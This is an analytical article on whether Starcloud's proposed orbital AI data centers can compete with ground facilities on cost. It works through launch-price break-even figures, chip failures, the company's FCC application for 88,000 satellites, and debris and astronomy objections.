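Johnston says orbital data centers will match ground ones on cost once launch falls to about $500 per kilogram. Whether he is right depends on which cost he means. A developer might compare the capital cost of building and launching each megawatt, and on Starcloud's own figures orbit breaks even on that at a launch price close to $500. A lender would spread the capital cost over the years each facility lasts and add the electricity bill, which roughly halves the break-even price on the same figures. A customer renting GPUs pays for hours of working computing, so the cost of the chips counts too, including the ones that fail. On that measure, orbit could be more expensive even if launches were free.

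### Johnston's $500 per kilogram

Johnston told MCJ that a solar project on the ground needs permitted land, batteries for the night, and solar cells. A satellite needs no land, almost no batteries and, he says, an eighth of the cells, so launch is its main extra cost. By his reasoning, orbit becomes cheaper when launch costs less than the savings on land, batteries and cells. He told Sequoia Capital that the break-even launch cost would be closer to $1,000 if permitted land keeps getting more expensive.

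This is believable as a comparison of purchase prices. Starcloud-3 would weigh 15 tons per megawatt, so launching a megawatt at $500 per kilogram would cost $7.5 million. To supply a megawatt around the clock, a good American solar farm needs about 4.2 megawatts of panels and perhaps 16 megawatt-hours of batteries. At $1 per watt and $200 per kilowatt-hour, both fairly typical of recent projects, the panels and batteries would cost $7.4 million, not counting land. But Starcloud-3 is supposed to last about five years, while the solar farm's panels last 25 years or more.

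Johnston told McKinsey that infrastructure in orbit could cost under $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million in the United States, because a satellite needs no backup power, chillers, cooling towers or AC-to-DC conversion. He didn't say whether the $5 million includes launch. At $500 per kilogram it can't, because launch alone would cost $7.5 million per megawatt. Adding launch brings the total to up to $12.5 million, at the low end of his range for the ground.

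The break-even launch price for capital cost is

L = (G − S) / M

where G is the cost of a megawatt on the ground, S is the cost of the satellites without chips or launch, and M is their mass. With Johnston's figures, L is between $467 and $667 per kilogram, so his $500 follows from them.

The ground figure is sound, since *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost study from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, uses the same range for data centers connected to the grid. The $5 million is much less certain, because it implies that Starcloud can build a three-ton satellite, without its chips, for $1 million. *The $200/kg Threshold* (Harper, 2026) allows $8 million per megawatt for the spacecraft, which would lower the break-even to between $267 and $467. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts satellite hardware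 at $22 million per megawatt today and says that it has to fall to $11 million, and that launches must also get cheaper and satellites lighter.

### Launch prices now and later

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. At the rocket's maximum payload of 22,800 kilograms, that is about $3,250 per kilogram. Most customers pay more per kilogram. As Contrary Research's *Breaking down the orbital launch market* explains, a customer who buys a whole flight pays the full price, however light the satellite.

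Launching small satellites on shared flights costs even more. According to New Space Economy, SpaceX charged $7,000 per kilogram to sun-synchronous orbit in February 2026. At that rate, launching one Starcloud-2 would cost about $3.2 million, or nearly $400 million per megawatt.

Several analyses put today's launch price much lower. Forethought and the consultancy BCG both use about $1,500 per kilogram. That is closer to the $1,800 that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give for Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's larger rocket, than to any price available to a Falcon 9 customer.

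The table uses Johnston's $5 million for the satellites and 15 tons per megawatt.

| Launch price per kg | Launch cost per MW | Total per MW, without chips |
|---|---|---|
| $3,250 (Falcon 9, full) | $48.8 million | $53.8 million |
| $500 | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |
| $200 | $3.0 million | $8.0 million |
| $100 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Ground data center | none | $12–15 million |

Starship wouldn't have to be very cheap to reach $500 a kilogram. If it can carry 150 tons, the weight of 50 Starcloud-3s, SpaceX would have to sell a flight for $75 million, about what it charges for a Falcon 9 flight today. To reach $200 a kilogram, it would have to sell the Starship flight for $30 million.

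SpaceX's own costs could fall well below either price. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a future version of Starship would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it used each rocket only once, and $60 or less if it used each part ten times. The cost can't fall below about $8 per kilogram, which is the cost of the fuel. But Starcloud has to pay whatever SpaceX charges. If SpaceX used each part ten times and made a 75% profit margin, the highest estimate the researchers found of its current margin, customers would pay just under $250 per kilogram.

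They also projected launch prices from SpaceX's history, in which the price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. Starting from Falcon Heavy's price of $1,800 and a total of about 400 tons launched, the price would reach $200 after another 370,000 tons. That is about 1,800 Starship flights at 200 tons each, or 180 a year until around 2035. At the same rate, reaching $500 would take about 21,000 more tons, or 140 flights at 150 tons each.

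Recent prices are a reason to doubt this curve. Since Falcon Heavy first flew in 2018, SpaceX has launched thousands of tons of Starlink satellites, enough to cut prices by nearly half if the curve held. Instead, the Falcon 9 list price rose from $62 million in 2018, according to New Space Economy, to $74 million, which is only a slight fall after inflation. SpaceX has had little competition to force its prices down. Google's researchers expect rivals such as Blue Origin to change that. They also warn that their result depends heavily on the starting point.

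### Five years in orbit and fifteen on the ground

Comparing purchase prices favors Starcloud because it leaves out how long each facility lasts. Nishball and colleagues assume that a ground data center lasts 15 years and a satellite five. Spread evenly over 15 years, the ground data center's price of $12 million to $15 million per megawatt comes to $0.8 million to $1 million per megawatt a year.

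The ground site also has to buy electricity. Nishball and colleagues assume a price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers that draw 80% of their maximum power on average, and 35% more power for cooling and other losses. Electricity then costs about $820,000 a year, which brings the ground site's total to between $1.6 million and $1.8 million a year. Starcloud's $12.5 million over five years is $2.5 million a year, roughly 40 to 50% more.

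With E for the yearly electricity bill, the break-even becomes

L = [5 × (G/15 + E) − S] / M

which gives $210 to $275 per kilogram. The next table shows how the answer moves as the comparison takes in more costs. Every row uses Starcloud's own mass and satellite cost.

| What the comparison includes | Break-even launch price per kg |
|---|---|
| Capital cost only | $467–667 |
| Capital spread over 5 and 15 years, plus ground electricity | $210–275 |
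| The same, with 10.3% interest on both | $275–375 |
| The same, with 15% interest for orbit and 10.3% for the ground | $210–300 |
| Operating costs for both, without interest | $25–90 |

If orbital and ground data centers pay the same interest rate, interest slightly favors orbit, because the owner of a 15-year building carries debt for longer than the owner of a satellite. But lenders will probably charge more for a new kind of satellite. Nishball and colleagues assume that the rate for orbit starts at 15% and falls to the ground rate over about ten years.

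The last row adds the cost of controlling the satellites and carrying their data. Nishball and colleagues expect this to fall to 15 cents per GPU-hour by the mid-2030s, or about $690,000 a year per megawatt. That is high for satellites that are meant to run themselves, and Starcloud might spend less by operating a large fleet of identical ones. But if the cost is close to that figure, free sunlight saves much less than Johnston suggests.

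The break-even is just as sensitive to the satellite's cost and weight. If the satellite costs Harper's $8 million per megawatt instead of $5 million, the break-even falls from between $210 and $275 to between $8 and $74. If it costs $5 million but weighs 25 tons per megawatt, the break-even is about $125 to $165. Starcloud-3's three tons work out to 25 tons per megawatt of the power still reaching its chips after five years.

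Nishball and colleagues put the full cost of on-site generation at 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the yearly break-even rises to between $280 and $535. Johnston's $500 could therefore be right for a customer whose only alternative is the most expensive on-site power, as long as Starcloud meets its targets for mass and satellite cost.

### Old chips and dead chips

Losing the satellite along with its chips adds to Starcloud's costs, even though operators replace AI chips after about five years anyway. The chips cost much the same in both places, but on the ground the next set goes into a building that the operator has already paid for, while Starcloud has to build and launch new panels and radiators. One reader of Forethought's analysis added that a ground operator can also replace chips early, if much better ones appear, and keep the building and its power supply.

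The reply would work if the building also became useless after five years, which would make the yearly break-even $740 to $940 per kilogram. That assumption has some merit, because new racks draw so much more power than old ones that some buildings will need expensive refits. But at ordinary electricity prices, a break-even of $500 per kilogram would be right only if the ground facility lasted just seven to nine years.

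Starcloud could also make its satellites last longer. Nishball and colleagues assume that, from 2032, robots will extend satellites' lives to ten years. The same reader suggested leaving the radiators in orbit while servicing spacecraft swap the chips. Johnston, who plans no robotic repair at first, told Sequoia Capital that satellites might run past five or six years because their power costs nothing after launch.

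Chip failure is a bigger problem than chip age. Nishball and colleagues estimate that the servers, networking and storage cost about $32 million per megawatt, more than twice as much as the ground facility that would house them. At that price, replacing an extra 2.6% of this equipment each year would cost as much as the ground site's entire electricity bill.

Including the cost of chips on both sides narrows the gap between orbit and the ground to about 10%. Over five years, with launches at $500 per kilogram, a megawatt would cost $8.9 million a year in orbit and $8.1 million to $8.3 million on the ground. But at Forethought's failure rate of 9% a year, about 80% of the chips in orbit would be working on average, so each working megawatt would cost $11.2 million a year. A ground operator whose warranty covers replacements can keep nearly all its chips running, so orbit would be 35 to 40%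 more expensive, and even free launches wouldn't close that gap. At $100 per kilogram, orbit would break even only if no more than about 2% of chips failed each year.

The warranty makes a large difference to this result. Forethought assumes that replacing dead chips costs the same in orbit as on the ground, so the only extra costs it counts for orbit are the panels, cooling and launches wasted on those chips. That is fair if ground operators pay full price for replacements. Nishball and colleagues instead include a service charge of about $16,000 for a ground cluster of 16 GPUs, less than 2% of its price. They say that 3 to 6% of GPUs on the ground need human attention each year, and they give the orbital cluster 20% spares because no technician can reach it.

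### Why independent estimates differ

| Analysis | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launch with the ground electricity bill | Roughly equal at $200/kg |
| Forethought | Solar power in orbit with off-grid power on the ground | Equal at about $250/kg |
| Forethought | Whole data centers | Equal at about $100/kg |
| Harper | Orbital and ground data centers | Orbit competes widely at about $50–150/kg |
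| Turyshev | Launch and satellite, at 40 tons per MW, with the ground facility | Equal if the two together cost $250–1,000/kg |
| Nishball and colleagues | Cost per unit of computing | Equal in about 2040 |
| BCG | Total cost over 20 years | Orbit about 1.5 times as expensive in ten years, 1.1 to 1.2 times at best |

Google's $200 per kilogram is the least demanding test in the table. Its researchers chose that launch price because SpaceX and others often cite it, then compared the resulting launch cost with what data centers spend on electricity. At $200 per kilogram, launching a 575-kilogram, 28-kilowatt Starlink satellite would cost $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life, while American data centers spend between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt a year on power. At $3,600 per kilogram, the Falcon 9 price the researchers use, the launch would cost $14,700 per kilowatt per year. Starcloud-3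 would pass the same test at $500 per kilogram, with a launch cost of $1,500 per kilowatt per year. But the test leaves out the price of the satellite, and Google's researchers say it isn't a full economic analysis.

Harper's threshold is lower mainly because the satellite is heavier and more expensive. The reference design weighs 41.4 tons per megawatt, and Harper puts a ground building at $10 million to $14 million per megawatt. With those numbers and the $8 million for the spacecraft, the capital-cost formula gives $48 to $145 per kilogram, almost exactly Harper's range.

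Turyshev assumes a similar mass. The range in the table is wide because the assumed cost of the ground facility runs from $10 million to $40 million per megawatt. At $12.5 million, orbit would be cheaper only if launch and construction together cost less than about $310 per kilogram. Johnston's figures imply $333 for construction alone, though a heavier satellite might cost less per kilogram to build. Turyshev then adds penalties for communications, operations and lost satellites. Losing 10% of the satellites a year raises the cost of the computing they deliver by 27%.

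At the other extreme, van Berkel calls launch costs modest, at $2 billion per gigawatt compared with $35 billion to $60 billion to build on the ground. The launch figure assumes Musk's target of ten tons per megawatt and $200 per kilogram. It excludes the cost of building the satellites and the chips, while the ground figure includes the chips.

BCG's result is the hardest for Johnston to answer because it covers almost exactly his launch price. Its middle case cuts launch costs by 67%, from $1,500 to about $500, and halves the satellite's weight to roughly ten tons per megawatt, lighter than Starcloud-3. Orbit still costs 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the ground, depending on how many satellites fail. Most of the difference seems to come from chips. BCG puts today's 20-year cost in orbit at $660 million to $750 million per megawatt, about half of it for GPUs, so the GPUs alone would cost more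 than the entire ground alternative, which BCG puts at $230 million to $300 million. BCG must be assuming that orbit uses up far more GPUs, probably because a failed satellite takes all its chips with it. Its failure rates run from 5% to 30%, but it doesn't say over what period, so it is hard to judge whether they are too pessimistic.

Nishball and colleagues estimate that in 2026 a small satellite carrying a 16-GPU cluster that draws 30.5 kilowatts would cost $10.91 per GPU-hour in orbit after allowing for spares, against $2.49 on the ground. Launch is only about half of the satellite's cost without chips, so even with free launches it would be almost four times as expensive as the ground facility. They expect mass production to bring the cost in orbit within about 30% of the cost on the ground by the early 2030s. In a second scenario, construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and stays low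 for decades, and the two costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s.

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, has published a calculator that lets anyone change the assumptions. The magazine article *Crunching the numbers* reports that the calculator puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt data center on the ground and running it for five years at $15.9 billion. That is too low to include the chips. It also counts the full cost of the building against its first five years, which favors orbit. Using Starcloud's figures, an orbital data center would match that total at a launch price of about $725 per kilogram. But at the current price the Futurum Group gives for satellite hardware, the satellites would cost $22 billion before launch.

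Johnston's threshold is higher than most of the others mainly because he compares purchase prices, assumes a light and very cheap satellite, and expects chips to last about as long in orbit as on the ground. A launch price of $100 to $250 looks like a better target for competing on yearly cost, but even that depends on Starcloud meeting its mass and cost targets and on few chips failing.

### Whether orbit would be faster

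A customer might pay more for orbit if it delivered computing sooner. Nishball and colleagues report waits of about seven years for a grid connection in northern Virginia, the largest American data-center market. They expect US grids, after the usual safety reserves, to go from 15.9 gigawatts of spare capacity in 2026 to a shortage of about 40 gigawatts by 2030.

By their estimate, opening a 200-megawatt data center six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt. For a satellite that weighs 15 tons per megawatt, saving those six months would justify paying another $130 to $170 per kilogram for launch. If orbit saved a full year, the yearly break-even would rise from $210–275 per kilogram to about $475–610, and Johnston's $500 would be reasonable again.

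Orbit is unlikely to save a year soon. Starcloud-3 will probably not fly before 2029, and developers on the ground can already avoid the wait for a new grid connection. Some are converting bitcoin mines that already have power, at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. Others install gas turbines or engines on site, at $15 million to $20 million per megawatt. Nishball and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply half of new AI data-center capacity by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025. Turbines have long waiting lists and need air permits, but manufacturers are expanding, and turbines are a far more mature product than Starcloud's satellites.

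Building in orbit would be faster than building on the ground once Starcloud had a working factory and regular launches. It could then add ten megawatts with each Starship flight without finding a new site or applying for a new grid connection. The number of flights would still limit how much capacity it could add. Turyshev calculates that American data centers will need another 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average power each year between 2023 and 2028. Meeting that demand in orbit would take 17,000 to 46,000 Starcloud-3s a year, or 340 to 920 Starship flights with 50 satellites each.

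Chips may also be scarcer than power for some time. Nishball and colleagues expect shortages of advanced processors and memory to limit AI construction for the next few years, with some relief between 2032 and 2034. Until then, they expect data centers on the ground to have tens of gigawatts more capacity than the available chips can use. Satellites need the same chips, so launching one sooner would be of little use to a customer who couldn't get chips for it.

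## The application for 88,000 satellites

Starcloud applied to the FCC on February 4, 2026, to launch and operate up to 88,000 satellites as a distributed data center (Starcloud, 2026), well before anyone knows whether data centers in orbit can compete on cost. The FCC accepted the application on March 13, which opened it to public comment but didn't imply approval, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). When the FCC approved SpaceX's much larger system on November 25, it had not yet approved any other company's, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

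*Waiver Requests*, which Starcloud attached to its application in February, cites "$13.1B of letters of interest from hyperscale cloud operators". Johnston had given the same total in December 2025 for the 10-gigawatt agreement with Crusoe, which he called a contract. A letter of interest usually doesn't commit anyone to buy anything. Companies tend to choose their words more carefully in an application than in an interview, because the FCC can punish false statements. Starcloud and Crusoe may have signed something firmer by May, when Johnston said the agreement was signed.

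### The satellites

All 88,000 satellites would have the same size, mass, propulsion and communications, though their computers could differ. They would fly in dawn-dusk orbits between 600 and 850 kilometers up, in shells no more than 50 kilometers thick. They would send their data by laser through other companies' satellite networks, using radio only as a backup for commands and status reports, mainly just after launch and at the end of a satellite's life.

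This sounds like Starcloud-3, but Starcloud doesn't name the model in the application's main text or give its size, mass, power or launch schedule. The best clue to the mass is in Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, another attachment, which gives an area-to-mass ratio of 0.221 square meters per kilogram. The area is the satellite's average cross-section, which Starcloud calculated with a NASA formula:

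A = (A_max + A₁ + A₂) / 2

A_max is the satellite's largest cross-section from any direction, and A₁ and A₂ are its cross-sections from two directions at right angles to that one. For thin, flat panels that don't overlap, the formula gives about half their total area. A three-ton satellite with this ratio would therefore have about 1,330 square meters of solar panels and radiators.

That is close to the 1,360 square meters a satellite would need to deliver 200 kilowatts to its chips for five years. If 200 kilowatts is instead the panels' output when new, about 900 square meters would be enough, and the ratio would imply a mass of two tons. In both cases, the satellite would be over 20% lighter than one based on the most optimistic figures from Forethought and Turyshev. The ratio excludes propellant, which could explain part of the gap. The ratio also comes from a design rather than a finished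 satellite, so it is weak evidence that Starcloud can build one this light.

The debris report also confirms that the main computers would have to stop in Earth's shadow, because the batteries would supply only low-power systems. At 600 kilometers, the eclipse season lasts about three months, with up to 20 minutes of shadow in each 97-minute orbit. At 850 kilometers, it lasts about ten weeks, with up to about 16 minutes of shadow per orbit. Because the orbits all face the Sun the same way, the whole fleet would have its eclipse season at the same time. On the worst days, 16 to 21% of the satellites would be in shadow at any moment.

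### The size of the fleet

The table uses Johnston's figures for Starcloud-3 and the five-year life given in Starcloud's *Satellite Space Station Authorizations*, the technical form filed with the application.

| | Full fleet | Replacements each year |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 88,000 | 17,600 |
| Power at 200 kW each | 17.6 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Mass at 3 tons each | 264,000 tons | 52,800 tons |
| Starship flights at 100 tons each | 2,640 | 528 |
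| Starship flights at 150 tons each | 1,760 | 352 |
| Launch cost at $500/kg | $132 billion | $26 billion |

For the satellites to together provide the 20 gigawatts that Starcloud states, each would need 227 kilowatts. Starcloud may have rounded up, or it may expect later satellites to be more powerful.

Starcloud would need about three Starship flights every two days, each carrying 100 tons, just to replace satellites and keep the fleet from shrinking. The computers would cost far more than the launches. Nishball and colleagues estimate $32 million per megawatt for servers, networking and storage, which would put one set for the whole fleet at about $560 billion.

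Starcloud also told the FCC that data centers in space would be the most cost-effective way to deliver computing "this decade". Johnston now expects Starcloud-3 to fly in 2029 or 2030, which would leave the company about a year, or two at most, to achieve that before the decade ends.

### Why inference divides more easily than training

For inference, Starcloud could put a complete copy of a model on every satellite. A model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes up about one terabyte if each parameter uses one byte. That would fit on a computer with 72 Rubin GPUs, which has about 20 terabytes of fast memory. Software could send each request to any satellite with spare capacity, and only the request and the answer would have to travel.

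To train a large model in the usual way, each satellite would process its own batch of text and calculate how every parameter should change. The satellites would then have to average their results before any of them could begin the next step. If they passed the data around a ring, each exchange would take about

t = 2S / B

where S is the size of the full set of changes and B is the speed of each satellite's connection. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, S is two terabytes. With two of the 25-gigabit laser terminals that Starcloud has ordered, an exchange would take about 11 minutes. A rack of 72 GPUs on the ground, each with a 400-gigabit connection, could do it in about a second. Over 100,000 steps, a plausible number for a large training run, the satellites would spend two of their five years exchanging data.

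Some training methods exchange results less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, for instance, lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps at a time. If the satellites exchanged results only once every 500 steps, the average delay would fall to just over a second per step. But the finished model can get worse as the number of separate groups grows, and Starcloud would need many. Matching Johnston's estimates for the largest data center on Earth, 300 megawatts rising to three gigawatts, would take 1,500 to 15,000 satellites.

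The proposed network would make training even harder. The training data would have to cross other companies' networks. Satellites in different shells also wouldn't stay together. The orbital periods on Starcloud's technical form imply that a satellite at 600 kilometers would overtake one at 850 kilometers about every 31 hours.

Google's researchers want to get around the bandwidth problem by flying satellites within a few hundred meters of one another, since short laser links can carry much more data. Starcloud couldn't do this under its application, because it told the FCC that the proposed satellites would not operate close to other spacecraft. It said it would seek separate permission for any future system that did. A structure assembled in orbit would need that permission too.

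Starcloud wrote that the fleet would "train and operate" AI models, although Johnston has ruled out training leading models for now. The broad wording leaves Starcloud free to change its plans, and a single satellite with 100 GPUs could train small models or adapt larger ones.

### The waivers

Starcloud asked the FCC to waive four requirements. The FCC normally considers applications for the same radio frequencies together, in a "processing round", so that the first applicant can't shut out the rest. It also requires a company to launch half of its satellites within six years and all of them within nine. To enforce those deadlines, it requires a bond that can rise to $5 million. Finally, it requires the technical form to describe the whole fleet, but Starcloud wanted to describe only two representative satellites, one at 600 kilometers and one at 850.

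Starcloud argues for the first three waivers on the grounds that its satellites would barely use radio. It says they would accept interference from other systems and cause none, so they wouldn't keep anyone else from using the frequencies. This is a good argument about radio but a much weaker one about orbits, because 88,000 large satellites could leave less room for other operators even if they never transmitted.

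Starcloud may no longer need every waiver, because the FCC rewrote its satellite rules in 2026. According to the FCC's summary of the draft, the proposed rules would allow conditional approvals, change the processing rounds and remove the bond for at least some systems.

### Collisions and re-entry

Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, urged the FCC to deny or defer all of the waivers until Starcloud provides more technical detail. Its main objection in *SWF Filing* (2026), dated April 10, was that the FCC's safety limits apply to one satellite at a time. A risk that is acceptable for one satellite may not be acceptable for 88,000. Low orbit had about 15,000 active satellites at the time, so Starcloud's fleet alone would multiply the number by nearly seven.

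Starcloud puts the chance of successfully disposing of each satellite at 99% or better, with a target above 99.9%. With 17,600 satellites retiring each year, a 99% success rate would leave 176 dead satellites in orbit each year, and 99.9% would leave about 18. Starcloud calculates that a dead satellite at 850 kilometers would take 16.2 years to fall. If all the failures happened at that height, the number of dead satellites in orbit would eventually level off at about 2,850 with a 99% success rate, or 285 with 99.9%.

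The FCC wants satellites out of orbit within five years of the end of their mission. Starcloud's satellites would meet that limit only if their engines still worked, so the company plans three redundant propulsion systems on each one. It would also test new satellites in a lower orbit, where any that failed early would fall quickly.

Starcloud attributes the 16.2 years to the satellites' large surface area, which increases drag from the thin upper atmosphere. But larger panels are also easier for debris to hit. A satellite with twice the area and the same mass would fall in about half the time but sweep through the same total volume of space on the way down, so its chance of hitting small debris would be about the same.

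Working satellites should be much safer because they can move out of the way. Starcloud plans to act whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 100,000, which is stricter than the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. It says it will focus on "lightly used" altitudes, but Secure World Foundation points out that nobody has defined the term. An altitude with few working satellites can still have a lot of debris. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at about 860 kilometers in 2007, and an American and a Russian satellite collided at about 790 kilometers in 2009.

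The satellites could also add to the debris by leaking. Starcloud told the FCC that they will contain liquids that would persist as droplets if released. That statement could be a drafting mistake, or it could refer to the coolant, since the propellant is water-based and would evaporate. Turyshev's figures imply that each satellite has a 10% risk of a radiator puncture during its lifetime. At that rate, the fleet would have about 1,760 punctures a year, though valves could limit how much liquid escaped from each.

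Re-entry raises a similar problem of scale. The FCC's limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a falling satellite will injure or kill someone. If every satellite only just met it, 17,600 re-entries a year would cause an average of almost two casualties annually. Starcloud intends its satellites to burn up completely, which would make the risk far lower. In the main application it promises controlled re-entry, but in the debris report it plans on uncontrolled re-entry and says only that it will attempt a controlled one. Starcloud also describes the burn-up analysis inconsistently in the debris report, saying in one place that NASA's software shows it meets the casualty limit and in another that it will do the full assessment later.

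Secure World Foundation recommended that the FCC approve the fleet in phases, allowing more satellites only after the earlier ones had performed well. It also wanted an analysis of the risks from the whole fleet and a broader inquiry into very large constellations. Phased approval would do little to slow Starcloud at first. Even at its target of 100 satellites a week, permission for 5,000 would last almost a year. The failure rate of those satellites would also be far better evidence than the percentages in the application.

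### Brightness and the night sky

The American Astronomical Society (2026), which has more than 8,500 members, asked the FCC on April 13 to deny the application in its current form or to wait for an independently verified study of how the fleet would affect optical, infrared and radio telescopes.

The main problem is the orbit, which would keep the satellites in sunlight almost all the time. The society argued that many observatories would see them lit throughout the night, and that telescopes such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile couldn't avoid pointing at them. According to the society, Starcloud told the FCC that the system is "not economically viable at scale" without the near-constant sunlight of this orbit, which leaves the company little room to compromise.

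The claim about the whole night is too strong for most large observatories. These satellites would stay close to the line between day and night, and one at 850 kilometers is above the horizon only within about 3,100 kilometers of the point beneath it. At Rubin, 30 degrees south of the equator, the last ones would set at roughly 8 p.m. solar time and the first would rise at roughly 4 a.m. They could be above the horizon at midnight only at latitudes beyond about 55 degrees.

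In those evening and morning hours, however, someone directly beneath the orbit would have about 12,000 to 14,000 of the satellites above the horizon at once, more than the entire Starlink network today. Thousands would still be up when the sky became fully dark, although many would be low. Astronomers need the hours near twilight to search for asteroids that orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does, which they can't do at midnight.

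Starcloud promised "established brightness mitigation measures" but gave no brightness limit. The society also objected that the warm radiators would be bright in infrared, and that radio noise leaking from 88,000 powerful computers could drown out faint signals from space. This noise could be a serious problem even if Starcloud's backup radios stayed off.

The society also warned that metal particles from burning satellites could affect clouds and the planet's heat balance. At three tons each, the 17,600 satellites retiring every year would add 52,800 tons of material. Natural meteoroids and dust probably bring in 10,000 to 20,000 tons a year and contain much less aluminum. Scientists don't yet know how much harm this would do.

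The society's case for keeping the bond is less convincing. It called bonds a critical tool for ensuring that an operator can pay to dispose of its satellites, but this bond enforces launch deadlines, and even the full $5 million would come to only $57 per satellite.

### What SpaceX's approval means for Starcloud

The FCC's decision on Starmind, SpaceX's system of up to one million data-center satellites, is the best guide to how it will treat Starcloud. SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, and asked for the same waivers as Starcloud, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the application ten months later. If the FCC had taken as long with Starcloud's application, it would have decided in early December.

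Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) described the decision as a partial authorization that covers emergency communications and requires no further environmental review by the FCC. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reported that the FCC also imposed spectrum restrictions and safeguards against interference. The FCC's launch deadlines are much looser than the usual six and nine years. The last column applies the same percentages to Starcloud.

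| Deadline for SpaceX | Years after approval | SpaceX satellites | Equivalent for Starcloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 9 | 100,000 | 8,800 |
| November 2038 | 12 | 500,000 | 44,000 |
| November 2040 | 14 | 1,000,000 | 88,000 |

The timetable matches the International Telecommunication Union's for large constellations. The ITU is the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The FCC could easily give Starcloud this timetable as well. If it approved the fleet in 2027, Starcloud would need only one satellite in orbit by 2034 and 8,800 by 2036. At 50 per flight, launching 8,800 satellites would take 176 Starship flights. Starcloud could build the satellites in less than two years if its factory reached 100 a week. It would need a much higher rate to reach 44,000, because 100 a week can sustain a fleet of only 26,000.

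Astronomers are unlikely to persuade the FCC to reject Starcloud's application. Smith reported that the FCC considered effects on astronomy and the environment to be outside its jurisdiction, a ruling that left the American Astronomical Society "disheartened and dismayed". Secure World Foundation's objections about collisions could have more influence because the FCC does regulate orbital debris. But SpaceX's deadlines require a minimum number of satellites by each date, whereas phased approval would limit the number until the operator had shown that its satellites were safe.

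The approval could also affect where Starcloud puts its satellites. According to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, SpaceX's satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long and fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometers up. That range includes all of Starcloud's. SpaceX may use only a small part of it, since the FCC allowed six specific combinations of altitude and inclination. But if SpaceX fills the best dawn-dusk orbits first, Starcloud will have to fit its satellites around SpaceX's.

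Blue Origin has also applied for up to 51,600 satellites and a start-up called Orbital for 100,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation*. The four companies' applications, including Starcloud's and SpaceX's, total about 1.24 million satellites.

The FCC may still want more information from Starcloud before it decides. In September it asked another applicant, Cowboy Space, how big its satellites are (SatNews, *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are*, 2026). It could reasonably ask Starcloud the same question, since collision risk, brightness and the amount of material burning up in the atmosphere all depend on the satellites' size or mass.

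## The design for one very large structure

Before planning a constellation, Starcloud planned a single 5-gigawatt structure in orbit. Feilden and colleagues described it in the 2024 white paper, and the company now calls it Starcloud-4. Robots or docking spacecraft would have to assemble the structure from parts carried up on well over a hundred launches.

### Containers on a shared spine

The computers would go up in containers of about 100 tons, each filling a rocket's payload bay. Feilden and colleagues estimate that 300 racks would take up half the bay, leaving the rest for supporting equipment. At 120 kilowatts each, the racks would draw 36 megawatts, which the founders round up to 40.

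Each container would dock with a central spine through a single port with connections for high-voltage electricity, coolant and possibly thousands of pairs of optical fibers. The spine would hold the containers in place and house the network switches that link them. The containers would all be within a few hundred meters of one another, so a signal could cross the data center in a microsecond or two. Fiber can also carry far more data than the laser links between separate satellites, which is why this design suits training. Training data would arrive by laser or on small "data shuttles", spacecraft full of storage drives that would dock with the structure.

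The coolant connection may be the hardest part of the port to build. Feilden and colleagues assume that coolant enters the radiator at 35°C and leaves at 5°C. With water, each port would have to pass about 320 liters a second in each direction to remove 40 megawatts. They suggest a coolant that boils as it absorbs heat, where practical, because it can carry much more heat per kilogram. With ammonia, the flow would be about a tenth as large.

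The heat would also have to travel much farther than on Starcloud-3. By the founders' figures, a 5-gigawatt data center would need about eight square kilometers of radiator, so even if the panels surrounded the containers, some panels would be over a kilometer away. In the first version of the white paper, Feilden and colleagues called the cooling system "the most significant technical challenge" for a data center of this size. They removed that sentence from a later version and added a calculation of the radiator's output.

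### The size of the solar array

In August 2026, Deutscher reported that Starcloud-4 would have a 2.5-square-mile solar array. That is too small to generate 5 gigawatts. The white paper gives the dimensions as about 4 kilometers by 4 kilometers, which is 16 square kilometers or 6.2 square miles. *Space data center startup Starcloud raises $170M at $1.1B valuation* (2026), an earlier article from the same outlet, SiliconANGLE, gave the area as 6.1 square miles. Four kilometers is about 2.5 miles, so the later figure probably comes from confusing "2.5 miles square" with "2.5 square miles".

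An array's power output is its area times the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square meter) times the share it converts to electricity. The last column uses the white paper's assumptions that the cells are 22% efficient and cover 90% of the array, which give an overall efficiency of 19.8%.

| Array | Output at 23% overall | Output at 19.8% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km × 4 km (16 km²) | 5.0 GW | 4.3 GW |
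| 2.5 square miles (6.5 km²) | 2.0 GW | 1.7 GW |

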